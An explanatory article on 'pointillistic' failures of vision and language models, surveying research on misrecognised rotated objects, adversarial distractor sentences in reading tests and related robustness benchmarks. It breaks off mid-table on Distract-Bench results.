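# Pointillistic failure in vision and language models: errors on inputs close to ones the system gets right

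## What is a pointillistic failure?

In artificial intelligence, a pointillistic failure is an error that a system makes on one input even though it handles most inputs of that kind, including some that a person would consider similar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus introduced the adjective in February 2020. It presumably alludes to pointillist painting, which builds a picture out of separate dots that a viewer sees as continuous. In the same way, the system succeeds on scattered inputs, and an observer assumes that it can also handle the ones in between.

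Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, contrasted pointillistic intelligence with narrow and robust intelligence. A narrow system, such as a chess program, does one job extremely well but breaks down on a modestly different one, such as chess on a board of another size. Robust intelligence, which Marcus wanted the field to aim for, applies what it knows to a wide range of problems, as reliably as people expect of an ordinary adult. Pointillistic intelligence works in many cases and fails in many others, "ostensibly quite similar, in somewhat unpredictable fashion". Users of a chess program know roughly where its ability stops, but a pointillistic system fails on some inputs of the kinds it mostly handles, and users discover these failures as they occur.

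Marcus gave two examples. An image-recognition system that generally recognized school buses missed one tipped on its side on a snowy road. A reading system correctly named a quarterback when asked about a paragraph, but named the wrong one after researchers added one irrelevant sentence.

"Pointillistic" describes a pattern over many inputs, so a single wrong answer isn't enough to show that a failure is pointillistic. Someone also has to test neighbouring inputs and find that the system gets them right.

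### The systems, and how people score them

Both of Marcus's examples involve neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through layers of arithmetic. A network learns to recognize a bus through a training procedure rather than from rules written by hand. The procedure runs the network on a large set of examples, the training data, and after each error adjusts the network's numerical settings to make the right output more probable.

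A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 1,000 categories, on images of overturned buses. For each image, the classifier divides a total probability of one among the categories and answers with the one that gets the largest share, which is called the confidence score. A score of 0.98 for "school bus" doesn't guarantee that the answer is right 98 times in 100. A typical wrong label scored only about 0.21, but Alcorn and colleagues found some with scores of 0.7 and above, scattered across the whole range of positions they tried.

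An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. The boundary between inputs that are like the training data and inputs that are not can fall where no person would expect it, as in a toy example from Marcus. A small network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every number in its training data is even and so ends in 0. The network then copies 1110 correctly, even though that number was not in its training data. Given 1111, it returns 1110, still producing the final 0 that every training example had. A person who had understood the task as copying the number would see nothing new about 1111.

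A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... The model should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. Chatbots are language models with further training in conversation and in following instructions. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it what is lying on the road without supplying a list of categories.

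People usually compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers. A system's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Inception-v3, for example, has an accuracy of about 77% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy measures how often a system fails but doesn't show which items it fails on. Two systems can both score 90% even if one fails on all the hardest items and the other fails on scattered items that nobody could pick out beforehand.

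A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while its answers to individual questions change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, added about 21,000 characters of meaningless letter strings before benchmark questions and ran each question many times with and without them. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising on some and falling on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5's chance of a right answer fell by an average of 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. For another model, Mistral-Large-3, the average drop on the worst-affected tenth was 53 points on one benchmark. These figures are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the effect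 but did not remove it.

### Four conditions

Marcus's definition has four conditions, all of them required: the system succeeds on many inputs, it fails on others close to them, closeness means similarity as people judge it, and an observer has trouble telling in advance which inputs will fail. Suppose an office uses a program that correctly reads the dates on about 95 in 100 scanned letters. The letters it misreads look to a clerk just like the rest, and the clerk can't predict which one it will misread next. This program fails pointillistically because it meets all four conditions.

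| Condition removed | What the clerk observes | The fault that is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many successes | The program misreads most letters | It is bad at the job |
| Failures close to the successes | It reads every typed letter and no handwritten one | It has a narrow scope |
| Closeness as people judge it | The misread letters differ from the others by a few pixels, but those pixels are a blot over the year, and the clerk struggles too | Some letters are hard to read |
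| Poor predictability | It misreads every letter dated 29 February | It has a bug that follows a rule |

The fourth condition is the hardest to pin down because it depends on the observer as much as on the system. Marcus's number-copying network meets the first three. Its errors would look pointillistic to someone who had seen only a few of its answers, until they learned that the training data contained no odd numbers. The label can therefore be provisional, since errors that no one can explain today may turn out to follow a rule.

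Marcus's own evidence on language models shows how hard it is to establish the pattern. In a 2020 essay, The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the opening "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" and it continued with "Greek". Rome gave Italian and Shanghai gave Mandarin. He then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training data. Figueres correctly gave Spanish, but Mykonos gave Creole and Hamburg gave English. That looks like dots on a canvas. But GPT-2 picks its words partly by chance, and Marcus himself reported that its answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, so one answer per town can't show which towns the model reliably gets wrong. (A person from Cleveland may also speak fluent Spanish, which Marcus counted as a miss.)

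*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives a better-controlled example. It re-examines a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained to interpret a made-up instruction language. The network handled one pattern of instruction but failed on a minor variant. The paper compares this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The experimenters tested the network on 100 random instructions, varying which made-up word had which meaning. It always got 51 right, got 24 right only some of the time, and always got 25 wrong.

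Marcus's phrase "somewhat unpredictable" fits the experiment with meaningless letter strings, where an observer can do a little better than chance at predicting the shifts. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing which questions shifted for one model did not help predict which would shift for another. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, the average correlation between models was 0.00. Ambiguous wording in a question did not predict a shift either. A model's own uncertainty about a question, measured without the added text, had a modest correlation (0.21) with the size of the shift, but almost none with its direction.

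### Two senses of "near-identical"

People who write about these failures often call the inputs near-identical, and they mean one of two things by it.

In the first sense, the inputs differ by a small, measurable amount. Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of familiar objects in a simulated scene. They found that a classifier that labeled an object correctly in one position could mislabel it after a tilt of as little as 8 degrees.

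In the second sense, two inputs are similar if they differ only in something that a person judges irrelevant to the answer, however large the difference. Marcus's example of a bus on its side is similar to an upright bus only in this sense. A person would still call it a bus, but it has turned about 90 degrees and most of the pixels in the picture have changed. Photographers rarely catch a bus in that position, which is why Alcorn and colleagues class such images as out-of-distribution.

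Much of the argument about pointillistic failure comes from confusing these two senses of "close". A critic who says that the overturned bus is not close to anything in the training data is right in the first sense, but that doesn't refute Marcus's point that people expect recognition to carry over and it didn't. An error after an 8-degree turn is more surprising than an error on an overturned bus, and evidence that systems fail on overturned buses does not establish that they fail after such small turns.

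The letter strings of Zhang and colleagues change the input a great deal, but in a way that is irrelevant to the question. An irrelevant change can also be tiny, such as an accidental double space. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool that makes harmless edits to test questions, lists twelve cases in which a double space, a typing error or a similar slip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such flips happen but not how often.

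The two senses also need different checks. Anyone can verify an angle or count changed characters, but deciding whether a change is irrelevant takes judgement. For that judgement, *perturber* uses a separate language model to confirm that both questions in each pair mean the same thing, and other researchers ask people.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A system can fail on similar inputs in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity is changing the answer in response to a difference that should not matter, and overstability is treating two inputs as the same despite a difference that does matter.

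Jia and Liang (2017) contrast oversensitivity with overstability in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their example of oversensitivity is a pair of photographs that differ only by noise too faint for a person to notice, but that a classifier labels differently. Their example of overstability is the pair of sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which differ only in the name and the year. Only the first, if it were true, would tell a reader where Tesla moved in 1880. A system that accepts either sentence as the answer has matched the shared words and missed the different name and year.

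*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) gives an even clearer example. If we change a customer's "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee" and the assistant still promises to bring the coffee, the assistant is overstable.

Whether an error counts as oversensitivity or overstability can depend on what one compares. In Marcus's quarterback example, adding a sentence to the paragraph changes the system's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. That is oversensitivity if one compares the paragraph before and after the addition. Jia and Liang compared the sentences within the paragraph and diagnosed overstability, because the system failed to tell the sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. Both descriptions are correct, but the second comes closer to identifying a cause.

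The same two faults occur in image recognition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image networks react to changes that are irrelevant to the task and ignore a wide range of relevant ones. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers designed to resist small changes, some with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size could alter the label. They made changes below that size that altered what human labellers saw in the image. The classifiers kept the old label, as the proof required, but it was now wrong. A test that only checks whether answers stay the same would pass a system that gives the same answer to every input.

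### Other names for the same thing

"Pointillistic" is still mainly Marcus's term. Most of the relevant research uses the terms "robustness", "brittleness" or "jaggedness", none of which is an exact synonym.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs differ from the training data or change in ways that should not matter, and brittleness is the lack of it. *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, a university handout based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives the overturned bus as an example of brittleness. Brittleness is a broader term than Marcus's "pointillistic". A speech recognizer that understands only New Yorkers is brittle, but its owner can predict exactly which speakers it will misunderstand.

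"Jaggedness" is the newest of the three and has two meanings. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses it in a sense very close to Marcus's, for a system that is excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another after a small change in wording or context. Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, also uses it for low average error with failures on particular inputs, and produced this pattern in very small networks trained on an artificial game. More often the word refers to unevenness across different tasks, measured against what people find easy and hard, as when a system solves olympiad mathematics but gets a primary-school sum wrong. This unevenness may be entirely predictable, and the tasks need not resemble each other.

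## Why did image classifiers miss an overturned school bus, and do current models?

The overturned bus in Marcus's example comes from experiments by Alcorn and colleagues. The classifier probably missed it because nearly all the buses in its training photographs were upright, the way people usually photograph them. Alcorn and colleagues sampled poses that the classifier got wrong and searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of each kind of object for similar poses. They found none.

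The classifier also made errors when an object it had recognized was rotated by only a few degrees or shifted by only a few pixels, so missing photographs don't explain every failure. Some newer systems do far better on strange poses, and one from 2024 came close to human accuracy.

### How the experiments worked

Nobody has photographed one bus from every angle, so Alcorn and colleagues made their own pictures with a renderer, a program that turns a three-dimensional computer model of an object into a flat image. They bought about 100 object models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognized with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles, including a school bus, and most of the rest were things a driver might see near a road, such as a traffic light or a park bench.

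Six numbers describe an object's pose in the scene. Three are angles. Yaw turns the object as a turntable would, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The other three are shifts sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. Each point *v* of the object moves to *YPRv* + *T*, where *Y*, *P* and *R* are the rotation matrices for yaw, pitch and roll, and *T* is the combined shift. The object kept its shape and colours. The background was plain grey because classifiers sometimes get a label right from the background alone.

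Alcorn and colleagues looked for errors in two ways. In the random search, they drew the six numbers at random, rendered the object and checked the label. In the guided search, they picked a wrong label and tried to make the classifier give it. They changed each number very slightly, measured how the probability of the wrong label changed, and moved the object in the direction that raised that probability, repeating this up to 100 times. The guided search produced the chosen label in a median of 92% of attempts, against 78% for the random search. Their reported failure rates come from the random search, so they describe poses that nobody had picked to fool the classifier.

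A classifier trained on photographs might also fail simply because the pictures are computer graphics. To check this, Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object in 36 ordinary views, from 12 directions at three distances. Inception-v3 got 83.23% of these right, more than it gets on real ImageNet photographs.

### How often the classifier failed

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues rendered three million random poses, a million under each of three levels of lighting. Inception-v3's median accuracy across objects was only 3.09%, and its accuracy on the school bus was 3.48%. Scores ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. Lighting had little effect on accuracy.

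The objects' distance from the camera also varied at random. Many were far away and looked small, while others were too close to fit in the picture. Most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera, so some of the errors are due to size rather than orientation. The result therefore doesn't mean that Inception-v3 would recognize only 3 in 100 photographs of overturned buses.

The errors also occur outside the simulation. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their own objects in the same poses. Inception-v3 mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings whose matching photographs looked unlike those in ImageNet. It got about 45% right when the matching photographs looked ordinary, which suggests that something other than the pose had caused many of those errors. To motivate their work, Alcorn and colleagues cite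 a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. They suggest only that this view might have been out-of-distribution, and they did not test the car's software.

An observer could have foreseen many of these failures, so they fit Marcus's definition only in part. Errors covered most of the range of poses, and anyone who had watched the classifier mislabel a few overturned trucks would have expected trouble with an overturned bus. In one comparison, Inception-v3 mislabelled 83% of the sampled poses for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. (That overlap is less striking than it sounds. If the classifier gets 97% of poses wrong for each vehicle, it will often get the same pose wrong for all of them by chance.)

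An object's shape may also matter. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and the error rates were only 4%, 4% and 5%. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of nearly half, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

Predicting which wrong label a classifier would give was much harder than predicting that it would make an error. Inception-v3 put the 30 objects into 797 different wrong categories, with a median of 240 per object, counting only labels with a confidence above 0.7.

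### Errors after small movements

The small movements fit the definition of pointillistic failure better. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for it while keeping the other five fixed, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error.

| What changed | Share of new values that produced an error | Typical smallest change that produced an error |
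| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's size in the image |
| Height in the image | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |

The figures in the table are medians, so half of the objects had a typical smallest change below 8.02° of pitch. The figures also depend on how finely one searches. A hundred random angles around a full circle lie 3.6° apart on average, so a denser search might have found errors after smaller turns.

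A person would see no relevant difference between a bus and the same bus two pixels to the left. The images in these pairs are measurably near-identical, yet the classifier gets one right and the other wrong, and an observer couldn't predict the error by looking at them. Photographers' habits explain these errors less well, since a photograph could easily show the bus two pixels further left. Alcorn and colleagues hypothesized that the training photographs leave out uncommon poses and that the networks are fragile even close to familiar ones.

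The starting poses were random, however, and many were probably unusual ones that the classifier only just got right. Its median confidence in correct answers was 0.41. The experiment therefore shows that recognition is patchy across the whole range of poses, but it is weaker evidence about a bus that starts upright in the middle of the picture.

### Other networks, and an attempt at retraining

Other networks failed on the same images. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet, an older classifier, got a median of 99.9% of them wrong, and ResNet-50, another widely used one, got 99.4% wrong. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of randomly chosen poses wrong, so it shared errors with Inception-v3 mainly because both failed on almost all poses. The networks also usually gave different wrong labels. AlexNet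 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 27.7%.

The result for YOLOv3 is more informative because YOLOv3 is an object detector, which finds objects as well as labelling them, and its developers trained it on different photographs. For the 13 objects that both systems could recognize in ordinary views, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong and succeeded on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 got right. So the same poses were harder for both systems. YOLOv3 recognized the school bus in all 36 ordinary views but in only 4 of the 1,350 difficult ones.

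To reduce these errors, Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 pictures of each of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data, all in poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects of the same kinds, such as a second model of a vehicle already in the training set, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

AlexNet had evidently learned to recognize 30 particular objects in strange poses, and little of this carried over to other objects of the same kinds. The experiment made this likely because it used only one example of each kind, so AlexNet could tell the 30 apart by colour or surface detail without learning anything about shape. The new pictures also had their own 30 categories and all shared a grey background, which set them apart from every ordinary photograph. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that training on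 many more objects would work better, but no public collection was large and realistic enough for them to try this.

### Newer image classifiers

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the experiment with 38 newer networks. They rotated 17 objects in two-degree steps, about one axis at a time and against three backgrounds, and kept each object's size fixed. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on rotated objects than on objects within 10 degrees of upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

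Every network did worst on objects turned by 90 degrees, roughly the position of a bus on its side. The angle therefore helps predict when a network will fail, but not which objects it will miss. The best network in the test, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, recognized a forklift extremely well in all orientations, but it labelled a cannon turned by 90 degrees as a harp or a guillotine. Abbas and Deny also found some errors that a person would make, such as mistaking a hammerhead shark for another shark when its head was out of sight.

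Networks with more training images generally did better. The developers of the best one trained it on about 300 million images, rotating and distorting many of them. Rotating a flat picture of a bus never reveals its underside, as turning the bus itself can. The network performed very well on rotated pictures and less well on rotated objects. Another network, trained on 3.6 billion images with no rotated ones, did no better.

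When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also shrank them, accuracy fell further, to 75% for the best network. For most networks, they could predict the score by multiplying the network's accuracy on rotated objects by its accuracy on shrunken ones. A network that recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones should recognize about 56% when both changes apply. This helps explain Inception-v3's very low score, since Alcorn and colleagues varied the angles, position and distance at once.

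The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects, and accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on comparable ordinary photographs. This was probably an easier test of unusual poses, because people walking around an object rarely film it from underneath.

### People and vision-language models

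None of these experiments tested people, so they could not show how many of the pictures were hard for people to recognize too. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and machines on the same 147 images. The images showed 51 kinds of object without a background, 51 of them upright and 96 rotated. For each image, the viewer chose between two labels, one right and one wrong. The study tested 24 people, five vision networks that take images but no text, and seven vision-language models.

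| Viewer | Upright objects correct | Rotated objects correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Five pure vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
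| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited viewing time, people recognized rotated objects as well as upright ones, taking about two seconds per picture. The accuracy of SWAG, the best pure vision network, dropped from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. Google's two Gemini models nearly matched people, but other vision-language models of the same period did not. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have been different, or it may have checked each label against the picture, but the second explanation would also apply to the other vision-language models.

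People did much worse when the picture appeared for only a fraction of a second before a flickering pattern replaced it. At 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the pure vision networks but made different mistakes. All five networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people got it right even at that speed. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on its details.

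When Ollikka and colleagues rotated objects by up to 10 degrees from their canonical upright pose, the five networks still scored between 91.1% and 100%. Inception-v3 made errors after turns of about 8 degrees, but those turns began from random poses. Together, the results suggest that networks tolerate small turns better when objects start in a canonical pose.

The choice of images made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose the rotated images based on the answers of the EfficientNet that did best in Abbas and Deny's test, and it had got 45 of the 96 wrong. They report that it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The pure vision networks averaged 80.0% on the images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. If it had failed on only 14.5% of the images in the set, the networks' average would have been roughly 76%, which is still far below people.

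Given those two averages, knowing where one network fails on rotated objects helps predict where another will fail. In the experiment with meaningless letter strings, however, knowing which questions shifted for one model did not help predict the results for other models.

Inception-v3's 3.09% and SWAG's 70.1% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. Inception-v3 had to pick from 1,000 categories, where guessing would score 0.1%, and SWAG had to pick from two, where guessing would score 50%. A system that recognized only 40% of the objects and guessed the rest would score 70% in the two-label test. Ollikka and colleagues changed only the orientation of the objects, whereas Alcorn and colleagues also changed their position and distance. Abbas and Deny's comparison of 38 networks on one set of images is better evidence that classifiers have improved.

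### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

Most rotation tests of newer vision-language models measure reasoning about rotation rather than recognition of rotated objects. A person can name an overturned bus without working out how far it has turned, and a model might too. None of the tests described below required a model from 2025 or 2026 to name an overturned vehicle. Gemini's scores make it plausible that current models can, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22 points apart on the same images, so one company's results don't reliably predict another's.

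*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,708 multiple-choice questions about scenes that several cameras had filmed around a robot. Models had to judge, for example, which of two objects was closer or whether a movement of the robot's arm would work. People answered 91.04% of the questions correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 56.41% correctly. Random guessing gave about 20%. Turning the camera views upside down lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 18.73 points, the largest drop of any model tested.

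That drop is hard to interpret. GPT-5's score had further to fall than the others, since many models were already close to guessing. Feng and colleagues also describe the views as "vertically flipped". Turning a camera upside down swaps left and right as well as top and bottom, but a vertical mirror flip swaps only top and bottom. If they used a mirror flip, some of the loss could come from the mirroring. Either way, the questions were about positions and movements, so a model could recognize every object on the table and still get them wrong.

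A simpler task is to say which way up a picture is. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified upside-down images with over 70% accuracy, but they were less accurate on sideways images. When prompted to reason step by step, every model improved on upside-down images, but the Gemini models got better at images turned by 90 degrees and worse at those turned by 270 degrees.

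Sideways pictures can reach a model by accident. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) explains that some image files store a photograph on its side, with a tag specifying how software should rotate it. If the tag is missing or wrong, the model receives the photograph sideways. The paper measures how accurately systems that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several photographs work out where each camera was. In its tests on real scenes, one to five photographs in each set of twelve were sideways.

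In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reading a rotated picture separately from predicting how a picture would read after rotation. Their test, RotOutBench, includes 342 short strings that form a different string when turned upside down. For example, 16 becomes 91. When they asked nine small, openly available models to read the strings in pictures, six scored above 93% on both the original and upside-down versions. They then showed the models only the original and asked how it would read upside down. The best model got 6.14% right. Models that accept plain text had similar trouble when given the strings as text, so misreading the pictures was not the main problem.

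A high reading score here is no evidence that a model can recognize upside-down things, because the researchers chose characters that are still legible after the turn. The picture of 91 looks like any other picture of 91. Another part of RotOutBench comes closer to testing recognition, with 68 pictures, such as optical illusions and icons, that show one thing upright and something else upside down. All nine models scored 12 to 19 points lower on interpreting the upside-down version. But these pictures have a hidden second meaning, unlike an ordinary photograph of an overturned bus.

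The most recent of these tests is OR-Bench, from *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 12 models two views of the same product on a turntable and asked whether it had turned and by how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected a turn with 97.9% accuracy. It classified the turn as small, medium or large with 53.1% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. The 12 models averaged 40.5%.

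The wrong answers followed a pattern. When asked for exact angles, three of the open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and they kept doing so when the researchers removed the pictures. The models' internal signals still contained some of the information needed. A simple statistical classifier trained on those signals judged the rough size of a turn better than the models did in their answers. When the researchers extracted this information and gave it to three models as text, average scores across the eight OR-Bench tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

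Every object in OR-Bench stood upright and turned only about its vertical axis, so the test includes nothing like a bus on its side.

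## Why can irrelevant material change a correct answer?

A distractor is material that someone adds to an input without changing the correct answer, such as the extra sentence in Marcus's quarterback example. The reading system in that example probably looked for words that resembled the question, and the researchers had written the extra sentence to resemble the question.

Researchers have since found similar errors in image recognition, arithmetic and questions about documents. Distractors tend to cause the most errors when they resemble the question or look like a step in the solution. This resemblance explains only part of the effect, because unrelated text also lowers some systems' scores.

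### The sentence about Jeff Dean

The quarterback example comes from Jia and Liang, who tested reading systems on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a word or phrase in the paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

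Marcus used this example in 2020 to illustrate a general weakness of AI, but it comes from BiDAF, a model built only for reading comprehension and not a large language model like the ones behind chatbots. BiDAF estimates where in the paragraph the answer starts and ends and returns the words in between, so every added sentence gives it more phrases to choose from. The example is evidence about purpose-built reading models from 2017, and finding out whether chatbots make the same mistake requires separate tests.

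Jia and Liang produced their distractors in four steps. They illustrate them with a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution.

1. A program alters the question so that the real answer no longer fits. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. It has one fake answer for each of 26 types, which is why a question about a person gets "Jeff Dean". The fake answer here is "Central Park".
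3. Using about 50 grammatical rules, the program combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar. Three others then throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

Jia and Liang scored the systems with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. Precision, *P*, is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of the correct answer's words that the system returned. *F1* is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system returns only "Elway", then *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and *F1* is about 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100.

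On a sample of 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang used, for each question, the approved sentence that led to the worst answer. When they instead added one approved sentence at random, the systems averaged about 47. People's scores fell much less with one random sentence, from 92.6 to 89.2.

Jia and Liang also checked by hand whether the sentences were irrelevant. In 100 of BiDAF's failures, they found only one sentence that a reader could take as answering the question.

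### Which questions went wrong

When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People who switched to a wrong answer took it from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, which suggests that most of the human errors were ordinary slips.

BiDAF was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its failures. The program that generates the distractor always changes at least one word of the question. In a short question, that may be enough to make the distractor look unrelated, whereas a distractor made from a long question still shares most of its words.

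The second feature was exact wording shared by the question and the original paragraph. They had a run of four words in common in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures. A close match in the original text presumably made the real answer less likely to be replaced by a wrong one.

Both patterns fit a system that matches words. They also make the failures less pointillistic than they first appear, since someone who knew about the matching could predict them better than chance. But a user who had seen only BiDAF's correct answers would have had no reason to expect a sentence about another player in another game to change an answer.

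A distractor didn't have to make sense. In another test, a program searched for the ten-word string that would lower a system's score the most, choosing from common words and the words of the question. The average F1 of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program could use only common words, the average fell to 46.1, so much of the drop, but not all of it, came from using words from the question. The strings also worked less well than the sentences against systems they weren't designed for. Strings tailored to one version of BiDAF cut its score to 4.8, but left a version of another system, Match-LSTM, at 58.4.

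### Training against one kind of distractor

An obvious remedy is to include distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with computer-generated distractor sentences that crowdworkers had not corrected. Its F1 score on paragraphs with distractors rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the 75.1 it scored on paragraphs without them.

They then changed the test by using different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean, and moving the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of a version that had never trained on distractors. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject a short list of names. AlexNet's retraining on rotated objects also carried over poorly to new objects.

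### Distractors in pictures

Adding an object to a picture is like adding a sentence to a text. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran a leading object detector on versions with the elephant in different places. In some, the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its results for the rest of the room also changed. It stopped detecting a cup or a book in some versions, and in one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

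Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how common this was by moving a pasted object across each of 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. A detector draws a box around every object it finds. They matched the boxes from before and after the pasting, and counted a placement as disruptive if the average overlap between boxes with the same label fell below one half. By this measure, 20.6% of placements disrupted the detection of the original objects.

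In many of these cases the pasted object covered part of another one, which could confuse a person too. When it covered nothing, the failure rate was only 4.5%, but those failures are harder to explain because every original object was still fully visible.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the detector mixes information from an object with information from its surroundings. They tested this on a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blanking out the parts of the box that weren't cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This mechanism differs from BiDAF's because the noise contained nothing that looked like an animal, whereas the Jeff Dean sentence contained another possible answer.

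Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges and combines objects that rarely appear together in photographs, so the pictures were out-of-distribution. But unfamiliar combinations can't fully explain the errors, because the detector also made them when the researchers copied an object to another spot in the same photograph.

In a newer test, Distract-Bench, models answer questions about images rather than detect objects in them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* It has 506 questions about charts, mathematical figures, everyday scenes and other images. Each image has a version with an added detail that is true, easy to see and irrelevant to the question. OpenAI's language and image models made most of the edits, following examples by human experts. People then checked every image and discarded those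 in which the added detail changed the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
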